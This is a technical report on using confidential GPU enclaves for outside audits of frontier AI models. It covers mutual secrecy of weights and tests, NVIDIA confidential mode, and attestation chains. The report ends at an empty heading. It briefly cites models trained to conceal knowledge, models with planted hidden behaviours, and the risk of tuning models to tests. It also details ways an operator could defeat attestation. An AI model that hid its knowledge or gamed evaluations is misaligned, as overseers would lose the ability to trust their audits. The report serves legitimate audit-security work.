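# Confidential GPU Computing for Audits of Frontier AI Models Inside Secure Enclaves

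## What an audit inside an enclave asks of the hardware

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data secret while a computer works on it. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before calculating with it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes methods for calculating directly on encrypted data as too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. Confidential computing instead isolates part of the machine, called an enclave or trusted execution environment (TEE), where even the machine's operator cannot read or alter the programs that are running.

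Companies use enclaves mainly to offer privacy to their customers. Apple now runs some of its private AI workloads in Google's data centers, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, and OpenAI is testing a similar service, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). An outside audit of a frontier AI model, one of the most advanced in existence, is a harder use of the same hardware because two parties bring secrets to the machine and each wants protection from the other.

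### Two secrets

The developer's main secret is the model's weights, the numbers produced by expensive training, because anyone with a copy could run the model. The developer also protects its code, the model's architecture and the details of its safeguards. The overseer, which might be a government institute or an independent evaluator, protects its tests and scoring methods.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define the conflict formally in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Let M be the model's owner and E the evaluator. Each has a private set P of things it wants to keep from the other, and a required set R of things it needs from the other for the evaluation to work. If P_M and R_E overlap, the owner is withholding something the evaluator needs. If P_E and R_M also overlap, the two have a mutual privacy problem. Weights and other model internals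 fall in the first overlap. The second overlap is less obvious, because the owner has no real need to read the tests. But it does want assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and handles sensitive material safely, and the easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work.

Tests lose their value once a developer has seen them. Questions can end up in training data, after which a high score may reflect memorization. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. A developer can also deliberately tune a model to the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's use of software that recognized the official emissions test and changed how the engine ran during it. A test of cyberattack skills may also contain material that is itself dangerous.

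Evaluators today mostly send their questions to an interface that the developer runs, so the developer could log every one. Some developers promise certain customers that they keep no records, but the evaluator cannot verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Sending the weights to the evaluator would put the developer at risk instead, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

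Auditors who keep their methods secret from the developer may miss problems. After one early outside audit, Anthropic remarked that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can supply most of that help by giving evaluators more access and information, though evaluators will have to rediscover some of what the developer already knows. This extra work seems worthwhile for an overseer whose task is to check the developer's own claims.

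An older solution is a neutral third party who sees everything and reports only the result. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, includes this option and another that replaces the third party with a confidential computing machine. The machine's advantage is that the two sides don't have to find a person or institution they would both trust with everything.

### What an enclave provides

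The confidential virtual machine (VM) is the form of enclave that suits an AI audit. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, and a cloud company runs many of them on one server. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, can ordinarily read their memory. Processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology encrypt a confidential VM's memory. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space, but it can read only encrypted data. The processor creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. These technologies cover the CPU, the server's general-purpose processor. Language models run mostly on GPUs, chips that perform the same few operations on large blocks of numbers at once, so the enclave must include them too.

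Secrecy alone is of little use if the operator can load software other than what the parties agreed on. The hardware therefore measures each piece of firmware and software as it loads by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The chip then uses a key it holds to sign a report of these measurements, called an attestation. Each party checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects, and only then sends in its secrets. A developer can store its encrypted weights anywhere and release the decryption key only to an enclave that passes this check.

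The signature is credible because the manufacturer put a secret into the chip and issued a certificate for the matching public key. That secret and the fixed code around it are the root of trust, which all later checks depend on. The wider trusted computing base includes all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold, from the processor's firmware up to the program that runs the model.

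An attestation identifies the software but is not evidence of its quality. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins. The hardware would measure it accurately, but an administrator could then log in and change the code. Gloria Z (2026) similarly notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a measurement taken at launch may not describe the machine an hour later. Both parties therefore have to examine the software beforehand, including what it permits after launch.

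### How a language model runs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a series of layers, and in every layer the GPU multiplies a list of numbers representing the token by some of the model's weights. The intermediate results are called activations. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations depend on the text and are normally discarded after use.

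The model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. Every decode step fetches weights from the GPU's memory again, so the speed of that memory often limits how fast the model can write.

Between steps, the GPU keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in each layer in a key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to process the entire conversation again for every new token. The cache grows with the conversation and can fill many gigabytes in a long session. Like activations, it mixes the two parties' secrets, because it comes from running the overseer's text through the developer's weights.

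The CPU directs the GPU's work from a separate chip. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, and that the CPU has to submit each one separately unless the software bundles them. In an enclave, those instructions cross a protected link between the two chips, so how a program submits work to the GPU affects how much the protection slows it down.

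### From a fixed benchmark to an investigating agent

A fixed benchmark suits an enclave well. The overseer prepares the questions and scoring code, the developer prepares the model, both approve the software, and the enclave outputs a score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes such a design, in which the enclave also attests the result for publication in a public registry. Its prototype tested Meta's Llama-3.1. *Auditor in a box* uses a language model as the auditor but restricts it similarly. Both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, steps and permitted outputs, and the plan can limit the output to a single yes or no.

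An investigating agent chooses its next test based on earlier answers. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of models with planted hidden behaviors. Its investigator is a second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to find its target's hidden behavior. Some of the investigator's tools vary the prompts. Others are white-box, meaning they read the target's activations or change them to steer its behavior.

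White-box tools matter because a model's answers can conceal what it has learned. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested this on models trained to keep a secret. When a user asked one of them, "what's my gender?", it refused to answer, yet its activations carried strong signals of the female gender. The models were small, so the result does not show how reliably such methods work on the largest ones, but an overseer who suspects concealment would still want to try them.

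Such an agent needs more from the hardware than a benchmark does. Its sessions are long, so the cache grows, and each test has to wait for the answer to the previous one. The agent's own model also needs memory and computing time, either beside the audited model or in another enclave with a protected connection. Its white-box tools copy activations out of the running model, which interferes with the optimizations that speed up decoding. These activations are sensitive because someone who collects enough of them may be able to reconstruct parts of the developer's model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that exposes selected internal signals but not the raw weights, along with controls on everything that leaves the enclave.

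The hardest requirement to meet is support for steps that nobody approved in advance. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the enclave runs code only after both parties have accepted it. An agent that writes a new probe every few minutes would have to either wait for a human reviewer each time or run code that the launch measurement never covered. *INTCC* (2026), a framework for interactive confidential computing, splits the system to avoid this conflict. One part handles the instructions that people give after launch, while a separate, measured part works on the sensitive data and releases results only through approved functions. The parties then agree on limits for all steps instead of approving each one, which is probably the only workable approach for an agent as well.

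### One model, one server, three parties

The running example is a model of about 750 billion parameters (weights) on one server with eight GPUs. The size comes from a trial reported by McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform. In that trial, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in confidential mode with white-box tools attached. At one byte per weight, the weights fill about 750 gigabytes. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory (141 each), which leaves somewhat under 380 for the cache, the captured activations and perhaps the agent's own model. At two bytes per weight, the model would not fit. The example is modest by frontier standards, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at up to a few trillion parameters.

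The audit involves three roles. The developer owns the audited model, the overseer commissions the audit and supplies the agent, and the operator runs and physically holds the server. One party can fill two of these roles, and which two depends on the site.

| Where the server stands | Who holds the machine | Whose secrets are within the holder's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | The developer | The overseer's: its tests, its agent and its unfinished findings |
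| Overseer's site | The overseer | The developer's: its weights, code and activations |
| Third-party cloud | A cloud company | Both parties' |

A working enclave keeps the holder from reading any of this. But the holder can still open the case, attach instruments, watch power use and network traffic, or switch the machine off, so the table shows who gains if the protection fails.

Developers will most readily accept an audit at their own site, because the weights stay in the building, but the overseer must then hide its tests from the party that would profit most from seeing them. At the overseer's site, the developer's weights are at risk instead. This risk is greater because an overseer can write new tests after a leak, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights. A cloud company has less to gain from the tests or the weights, but it could side with one party, and it may not be a third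 party at all. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced an enclave test of a Gemini model in which both the model and the cloud belonged to Google.

### Five requirements

For an enclave to carry the audit in this example, it has to meet five requirements.

1. Capacity: the protected memory must hold the model, the cache of a long session and the agent's working data, and the protection must extend across all eight GPUs and the links between them.
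2. Speed: the agent's tests follow one another, so delays add up and extra servers cannot shorten the chain. Outside evaluators often get little time to begin with, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out.
3. Proof of what ran: the overseer needs evidence that it examined the right model and not a better-behaved substitute, and the developer needs evidence that the agent used only permitted tools, including in steps chosen after launch.
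4. Secrecy in both directions: the weights must not reach the overseer, even piecemeal through activations or the agent's final report, and the tests must not reach the developer, even through patterns of timing, traffic or power use.
5. Acceptable trust in suppliers: both parties must be willing to rely on the companies that design the chips and certify their keys. The answer depends on who is asking, and *Auditor in a box* contrasts two users who both trust Amazon's cloud with a deployment between the United States and China.

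## How a GPU is brought inside the protected boundary

A confidential VM protects only the CPU and its own share of main memory. A GPU is a separate device with its own processors, memory and firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip). It usually connects to the CPU over PCIe, a standard link on which an operator can record or alter traffic. NVIDIA released the first commercial GPUs with a confidential mode in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the running example's H200. The later Blackwell and Rubin generations also have this mode.

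NVIDIA publishes overviews of the design but omits many details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the rest from tests on a single H100 in a server with AMD processors. The researchers added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, loaded modified libraries alongside the closed-source ones, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. These methods show much of what the CPU and GPU exchange, but the researchers had to infer what happens inside the GPU.

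### Root of trust and boot

NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and software, firmware and the host system cannot read it, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The GPU later uses this key to sign its attestations. Fixed code in the chip begins the boot process. Several small controllers then start one after another, each only after its firmware's signature is checked.

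Gu and colleagues take the boot order from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. On boards that have one, an external security chip made by Microchip starts first. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts next, followed by the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources, and then a security controller called SEC2. Both the external chip and read-only code inside the FSP check the FSP's firmware.

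The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, the program that controls the GPU from inside the confidential VM. The driver places two signed files in unprotected memory and sends the FSP their location and signature data. The FSP copies the first file into the GPU, verifies NVIDIA's signature and starts it. That program then loads and verifies the second, larger file. An operator can corrupt the files in unprotected memory, but the GPU will then reject them.

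A valid signature shows only that NVIDIA issued the firmware, so an old version with a known flaw would also pass a signature check. Microsoft explains in its account of the design that the GPU therefore measures its firmware, including SEC2's, as it boots. Outdated firmware then shows up in the attestation.

### Switching on confidential mode

The operator switches the mode on with an administrative tool. The GPU can store the setting in a small memory chip on its board, and the setting takes effect at the next reset. The operator could leave the mode off, so the attestation must also confirm that it is on.

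After the reset, the GPU marks most of its memory as a compute protected region. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, the FSP controller does this, but the company's patents describe a different controller, SEC2, doing it. The conflicting accounts show how little outsiders can confirm about the chip, though Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both controllers are inside the trusted boundary.

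### The session and its keys

The driver and the GPU must next establish a shared secret that the operator can't learn, even though the operator controls the hardware that carries their messages. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted connections. The driver opens a session with the GSP, and they perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the public values. The exchange alone would not reveal an impostor, so the GPU must also prove its identity with a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA.

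On an H100, the shared secret yields 44 keys:

- Six protect traffic with the GSP. Four of them cover commands and memory transfers in each direction, and two cover error reports.
- Six protect commands and data sent to SEC2, which can decrypt but cannot encrypt.
- Thirty-two belong to the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU. There are eight engines, each with separate keys for the two directions and for two levels of software privilege (8 × 2 × 2).

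Encrypted transfers use AES-GCM, a method that hides data and also detects changes to it. From a key K, a counter value IV and the data P, the sender computes a ciphertext C and a short tag T:

(C, T) = AES-GCM(K, IV, P)

The receiver keeps its own copy of the counter and recomputes the tag. If someone has altered C, the tags don't match and the transfer fails. Resending an old message also fails, because the receiver's counter has advanced. The changing counter also makes two identical blocks of data produce different ciphertexts.

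The method becomes unsafe if a sender uses the same key and counter value for two different messages, so the key has to change before the counter runs out. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically. But in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) excluded Blackwell and the eight-GPU Hopper mode from key replacement. On eight Hopper GPUs, the only way to get new keys was to shut down and relaunch the confidential VM. In the running example, a restart would mean reloading about 750 gigabytes of weights and losing the agent's cached session, so a long audit on that software should include scheduled restarts.

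### The firewall around GPU memory

Normally the host can read and write a GPU's memory and control registers through address windows on the PCIe link. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host's access to the protected memory region and most of the registers.

Gu and colleagues tested the register part of this firewall by reading a 16-megabyte window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero and 80.25% returned an error. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, so an attacker cannot tell whether a register exists at those addresses. But 1,042 locations, about 0.02%, still returned other values. NVIDIA says a limited set of registers stays open for managing the GPU, but it has not published what each one does. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones an operator could change.

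Once a compute engine inside the GPU has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks it from memory outside that region. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first. A malicious GPU program, perhaps one that an investigating agent wrote, therefore cannot write unencrypted weights directly to memory that the operator controls.

The driver rejects computing jobs until a "ready" flag is set. NVIDIA's attestation software normally sets it after the GPU passes its checks, but a user inside the confidential VM can also set it by hand. The flag therefore protects against mistakes but not against malicious software in the VM. Both parties need to examine the program that sets the flag, along with everything else they approve.

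### One block of weights, from disk to GPU

The block starts on a disk, where the developer has encrypted it with its own key. If the operator copies the disk, it gets only ciphertext. In the arrangement NVIDIA recommends, a separate key service releases the developer's key into protected memory after attestation.

Software in the confidential VM then decrypts the block. The VM's memory encryption hides the weights from the hypervisor and from anyone reading the memory chips, but not from a sufficiently privileged program inside the VM. If the overseer's agent runs in the same VM, the developer is more exposed at this step than anywhere else on the route. Gu and colleagues point out that the VM has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the VM also defeats the GPU's protection.

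The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the driver software encrypts the block a second time, with a copy engine's session key. It then places the block in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in shared memory that the operator can read. The operator finds only ciphertext there, but can see the size and timing of each transfer. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, confirmed that the CPU performs this second encryption by disabling its special instructions for AES-GCM, after which two-way transfer speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. The staging step is the main reason that confidential mode slows some programs down.

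A copy engine on the GPU fetches the block over PCIe. An attacker with an analyzer on the link records the same ciphertext that was in the buffer. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to the protected region of the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The weights are now in plaintext, and only the GPU's hardware, NVIDIA's signed firmware and the programs that the VM runs on the GPU can access them.

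When a white-box tool copies activations out of the GPU, a copy engine encrypts them and the driver software decrypts them into readable form inside the VM. At the end of the session, SEC2 can wipe the GPU's memory and delete the session keys before the next user gets the device.

### What rests on NVIDIA's word

Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data passes between the VM and the GPU. The model weights travel by the route they could examine least, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, whose runtime and user-level driver are closed-source. When they intercepted calls to an encryption library, they saw the CUDA driver use the copy engines' keys, which is consistent with the route described above. They still rated this route's secrecy and integrity as unknown and called their detailed account of it speculation. NVIDIA states that the GPU encrypts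 everything that enters or leaves it. On the other five routes, Gu and colleagues found that the driver and GPU encrypt or sign the main contents but leave some control information exposed.

The firmware of the FSP, GSP and SEC2 is also closed, as are the meanings of most registers and the details of how the GSP starts SEC2. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel drivers and attestation tools, so an overseer can inspect how the driver requests protection but has to trust NVIDIA about what the GPU does in response.

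### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, calls the accelerator landscape fragmented, and descriptions of a single product can conflict as well. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, tells customers that an H100 in confidential mode encrypts every write to HBM. This appears to be wrong. Yin and Wang describe HBM in both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as firewalled and unencrypted. As supporting evidence, they ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on a Blackwell B300, and confidential mode lengthened the run by only 0.12%. That result alone would not settle the question, since a fast enough encryption circuit could produce it too. But NVIDIA's release notes point the same way, because they list memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU's package.

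HBM sits inside the same sealed package as the processor, so an attacker cannot insert a probe between them as easily as on a PCIe link or ordinary memory. NVIDIA's threat model covers probes on those external connections but excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which Gu and colleagues say include opening the package to read HBM. They expect an attempt to carry a high risk of destroying the chip. The audited model's weights therefore depend on the firewall to block access by software and on the package to block physical probes. This protects a developer whose model runs at the overseer's site less well than encryption would.

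### What confidential mode disables

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode disables some GPU functions because they would leak information. These include a hardware debugging port called JTAG and the performance counters, which help programmers profile individual operations but could also let an attacker infer what the GPU is doing. The mode also restricts the server's remote-management controller to reading basic information about the GPU's health. Programmers who need the counters can start the GPU in a development mode that keeps the encryption but restores profiling. A GPU in development mode fails attestation, so an operator cannot secretly use that mode in place of the full one.

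Other functions fail because they depend on direct access to protected memory. A program cannot register ordinary VM memory for the GPU to use directly, and a network card cannot use GPUDirect RDMA to exchange data directly with GPU memory. Links to graphics software don't work either. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also rules out splitting one GPU between several users, at least on the RTX PRO 6000.

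The standard CUDA function for timing GPU operations did not work in confidential mode in August 2025, though NVIDIA listed it among features it might enable later. According to NVIDIA's 2026 account of its performance tests, the FlashInfer library gets around this by reading the GPU's global timer register. Programs inside the enclave can therefore still measure time, so the missing function should not count as a defense against timing attacks.

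White-box work remains possible because the program running the model can copy activations like any other data. In the eight-GPU Hopper mode, however, two separate programs cannot use CUDA's mechanism for sharing GPU memory. On the H200s of the running example, an overseer's white-box tool would therefore have to run inside the program that serves the model or receive copies through the CPU.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin compared

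The generations differ most in how they protect traffic between GPUs and in how many GPUs they can protect as a group. The Rubin column is based on NVIDIA's announcements, while researchers have tested parts of the other two.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted |
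| Traffic between GPUs (NVLink) | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Contents of HBM | Plaintext behind a firewall | Plaintext behind a firewall | Protected; method unspecified |
| Direct device access (TDISP) | Not offered | Announced; staging still in use in May 2026 | Unspecified |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

Direct device access would remove the staging buffers. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential VM give a device access to its private memory, and a companion standard called IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The CPU's security manager first uses SPDM to authenticate the device and check its measurements, and then the VM decides whether to accept it. After that, the GPU can read and write private memory without a second round of encryption in software. People in the industry call this trusted I/O or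 TEE-I/O.

For an audit, this would speed up transfers and leave fewer places where a programmer might forget to encrypt something. It would also make the VM's security more dependent on the GPU, because a compromised GPU could then read private memory directly. The GPU, the CPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standards.

NVIDIA has sometimes documented features before its software supported them. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct access on Blackwell as an available alternative in one passage and as a future one in another. Gu and colleagues found from the notes for driver version 590 that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication only in February 2026, and Yin and Wang still used staging buffers on their B300 server that May. The August 2025 white paper described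 encrypted traffic between Blackwell GPUs in groups of up to eight, but that month's release notes listed support for only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA now lists the B200 for use in groups.

That record warrants some caution about Rubin. NVIDIA describes a single security domain that spans a whole rack, including its own Vera CPUs, and VentureBeat and StorageReview report that the system encrypts every bus. The announcements do not specify whether Rubin encrypts HBM or uses TDISP. If the announcements prove accurate, a rack would have room for models far larger than the running example. NVIDIA would also supply both the CPUs and the GPUs in the enclave, whereas a Hopper system pairs NVIDIA GPUs with an Intel or AMD CPU.

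### Who controls the software underneath

The same GPU can run in arrangements that protect different parties. On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The tenant controls all the software on the machine, so there is no cloud company's hypervisor. NVIDIA specifies that the infrastructure owner is outside the trusted boundary, while the tenant's host software and administrators are inside it.

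This suits a developer that wants to keep its weights from a cloud company, but not an audit in which both sides have secrets. If the developer is the tenant, the overseer has to trust the developer's administrators with its tests. A confidential VM isolates the work from the host's software and administrators, whoever employs them. NVIDIA also offers confidential containers, which similarly isolate smaller packages of software. An overseer told that a server "supports confidential computing" should ask which of these forms it uses.

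### Other accelerators

Public evidence suggests that NVIDIA's rivals offer less support for confidential computing. A blog post by elsiejang1 says that Google's TPUs, the chips it designs for AI, did not yet support it, but the post is weak evidence and may be out of date. AMD's SEV-TIO extension lets a confidential VM on its CPUs admit a trusted device. A GPU would still need its own verified boot, memory firewall and encrypted connection, and there is no clear public evidence that AMD's data-center GPUs have all of these. Researchers have built confidential computing into other AI chips, including the IPU, but Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's implementation as the first commercial one for GPUs.

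Some frontier developers use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Google TPUs and Amazon chips as well as NVIDIA GPUs. A developer that serves a model on unsupported chips would have to move it to NVIDIA hardware for the audit. The overseer would then need some assurance that the model behaves the same there as in public use, since small numerical differences between chips can change its answers.

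## From a key in the chip to proof of which audit ran

A server's operator controls almost everything about it except the secrets inside its chips, so the operator's description of the machine is weak evidence. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists three ways to cheat a customer who has no attestation: run the work without encryption, alter the code before loading it, or run a different program altogether. Any of these would ruin the audit in the running example. The developer and the overseer therefore need a chain of signed evidence linking keys in the CPU and GPUs to the particular model, agent and session.

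### The CPU's quote

When a remote party asks for evidence from a server whose processors use Intel's TDX, the server returns a quote, Intel's name for a signed attestation. The party keeps its own copy of Intel's root certificate and follows the certificates for the chip's signing key up to that root. AMD's chain works similarly and ends at AMD's root.

Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, describe the contents of a quote. One 48-byte measurement covers the VM's initial contents. Four more registers can record software that loads later. Each of these holds a running hash. To add a component x to register R, the hardware computes

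R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(x))

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Nobody can remove or reorder an entry without changing the final value. The quote also contains version numbers for Intel's own firmware and a flag for debug mode, in which the hypervisor can read the VM's private memory. A final field of 64 bytes is free for the VM's software to fill.

A verifier has to check more than the first measurement. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for private use of language models, that measurement covers only the VM's firmware, so a verifier that checked nothing else would accept any operating system and any audit program.

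### The GPU's report

Gu and colleagues describe five certificates that the GPU's evidence depends on. Three belong to NVIDIA: a root, one for the GPU model and one for the authority that registers individual chips. The fourth identifies the GPU itself by its fused key. The fifth covers a separate attestation key, which the GPU derives by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The fused key signs the fifth certificate, and the attestation key signs the reports.

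NVIDIA's three certificates come from the driver, which an attacker may have altered. The verifier therefore replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. It requests the report only after these steps. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

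### Comparison with reference values

A hash is useful only if the verifier knows what it should be. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of accepted values, called Reference Integrity Manifests, for each version of the GPU's driver and startup firmware (VBIOS). The verifier reads the version numbers in the report, downloads the matching lists, checks their signatures and compares the accepted values with the records.

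Intel and NVIDIA can't supply such lists for the audit software, because the two parties assembled it themselves. The parties have to compute the expected values from the software they agreed on. In one arrangement in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the software provider and the platform operator register these values in the verifier. For an audit, this would let the operator help decide what counts as correct, so the developer and the overseer should each keep their own list.

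A passing result also depends on how strict the verifier's policy is. The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a sample result that accepts a CPU with out-of-date firmware and two applicable Intel security advisories. The GPU also passes, despite two components missing from the reference lists. The sample only illustrates the format, but real software can be lenient too. *OpenPcc*, for example, accepts CPUs with the status "OutOfDate". An overseer facing a hostile operator should set a minimum firmware version and reject anything older. Trask and colleagues explain that this works because the CPU's signing key depends on the firmware's security version, so a machine cannot misreport the version it runs.

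### A fresh number and a session key

An operator could save a valid report, change the software and then present the old report. To prevent this, the party requesting the report sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The signed report must include this number, and a saved report would contain the wrong one.

Even a fresh report does not show who is at the other end of the connection. An attacker in the middle could forward the enclave's genuine report together with the attacker's own public key. The developer would then encrypt its secrets for the attacker. *OpenPcc* prevents this by tying the key to the quote. The enclave generates a key pair at startup and keeps the private half in protected memory. With N as the nonce and K as the public half, the result D appears in the quote's free field:

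D = SHA-512(N ‖ K)

SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes, so D fills the field. The user's software recomputes D from the nonce and the key it received, and ends the session if the two values differ. An attacker who substitutes another key would need a new quote from an enclave that the user accepts.

The developer and the overseer should also compare the public keys they accepted, to confirm that they are connected to the same enclave. Otherwise, the operator could start two enclaves from the same approved software, send the developer to one and the overseer to the other, and load a different model into the second. Checking measurements would not detect this, because both enclaves would have the same ones.

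### Tying the GPU to the CPU

A valid CPU quote shows only that a protected VM exists somewhere, and a valid GPU report shows only that a protected GPU exists somewhere. They may be in different buildings. An operator could combine genuine reports from several machines to describe a single trustworthy machine that does not exist. The developer might then release its weights to a VM whose actual GPU has confidential mode switched off, and the operator could read both the weights and the overseer's prompts from the GPU's memory.

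The two reports have to be linked from inside the VM. Using the same nonce for both is not enough, because two different machines can each return a report containing it. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of AI models on TDX and H100 hardware, treats an attached GPU as untrusted until the VM has obtained and checked its attestation. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, likewise uses the CPU as the trust anchor and adds the GPU's evidence to each server's combined report.

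The free field in the CPU's quote can make this link visible to outsiders. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) nests the GPU's report there, along with details of the server. The field is too small for a full report, but a hash will fit. An audit could combine this with the session key:

D = SHA-512(N ‖ K ‖ G)

where G stands for the GPU's complete report. The CPU's signature then covers the nonce, the session and the GPU evidence together. This proves that the VM's software had that report when it requested the quote. Whether the report came from the GPU that the VM actually uses depends on the software, which should request it from the same device with which the driver set up its encrypted session. The parties can inspect that software, and the CPU has measured it.

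Kostal and colleagues propose a standard format for the outcome, with an optional field showing whether the verifier could prove that all components belong together. The field can be "true", "false" or "unknown". Under their draft, secrets should stay locked unless every component is both trusted and tied to the others. An overseer should require "true" and treat a missing field as a failure. Kostal and colleagues also assume that the hardware stays the same afterward. If someone adds a GPU to a running VM, the earlier result no longer describes the machine.

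### Eight GPUs and four switches

Four NVSwitch chips pass data among the eight GPUs of the running example. This traffic is unencrypted on Hopper, so a compromised switch could read pieces of activations. The evidence must therefore cover the switches too. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* also requires all eight GPUs to be in one confidential VM in this mode, which keeps other customers off the shared links.

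NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a run on eight H100s. The tool counts the devices and checks that each is in the right mode. It generates a nonce, collects reports from all eight GPUs and verifies them. It then generates a second nonce for the four switches. A topology check confirms that the devices are connected as expected.

This output would reassure an administrator inside the VM, but it is weak evidence for a remote overseer. The tool chose both nonces itself, and anyone can copy a screen of "SUCCESS" messages. NVIDIA also fixes the tool's acceptance policy, so an overseer can't make it stricter. A remote audit should supply its own nonces, collect all twelve signed reports and include them all in G. In the example, the topology result has no hardware signature of its own, so its credibility depends on the measured software that performs the check.

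The combined formats do not fully cover this case yet. Intel (2026) offers a service that verifies up to eight GPUs in one request, but describes the evidence as a list of GPUs, so the overseer should ask separately about the switches. The draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, but in the running example they must share it because no single GPU can hold the model.

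### Release of the weights

The developer's key service, which must be outside the operator's control, releases the key to the weights only after these checks. In the sequence NVIDIA describes, the verifier first issues a nonce, and the VM includes the nonce in the evidence it returns about the CPU, GPUs and guest software. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and rejects outdated evidence, unexpected firmware or software, revoked certificates and disabled security features. A key broker then confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's decision before sending the key to the VM over a secure channel.

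NVIDIA designed this flow for a company that runs its model on someone else's computer, so the model's owner also builds the VM's software. In an audit, the overseer must review that software itself before accepting it. The overseer should also encrypt its tests and agent with its own key and release that key only after its own verifier has approved the same enclave, so that neither party has to rely on the other's approval.

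Attestation takes little time. *OpenPcc* measured about 2.0 seconds for a complete attestation of one CPU and one H100, or 3.3 seconds for the first attestation. Almost all of this time went into gathering evidence and contacting Intel's and NVIDIA's services, while the user's own checks took 1.5 milliseconds. Eight GPUs and their switches would probably take longer, but auditors could easily repeat the process during an audit that lasts hours.

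### Measuring the model and the agent

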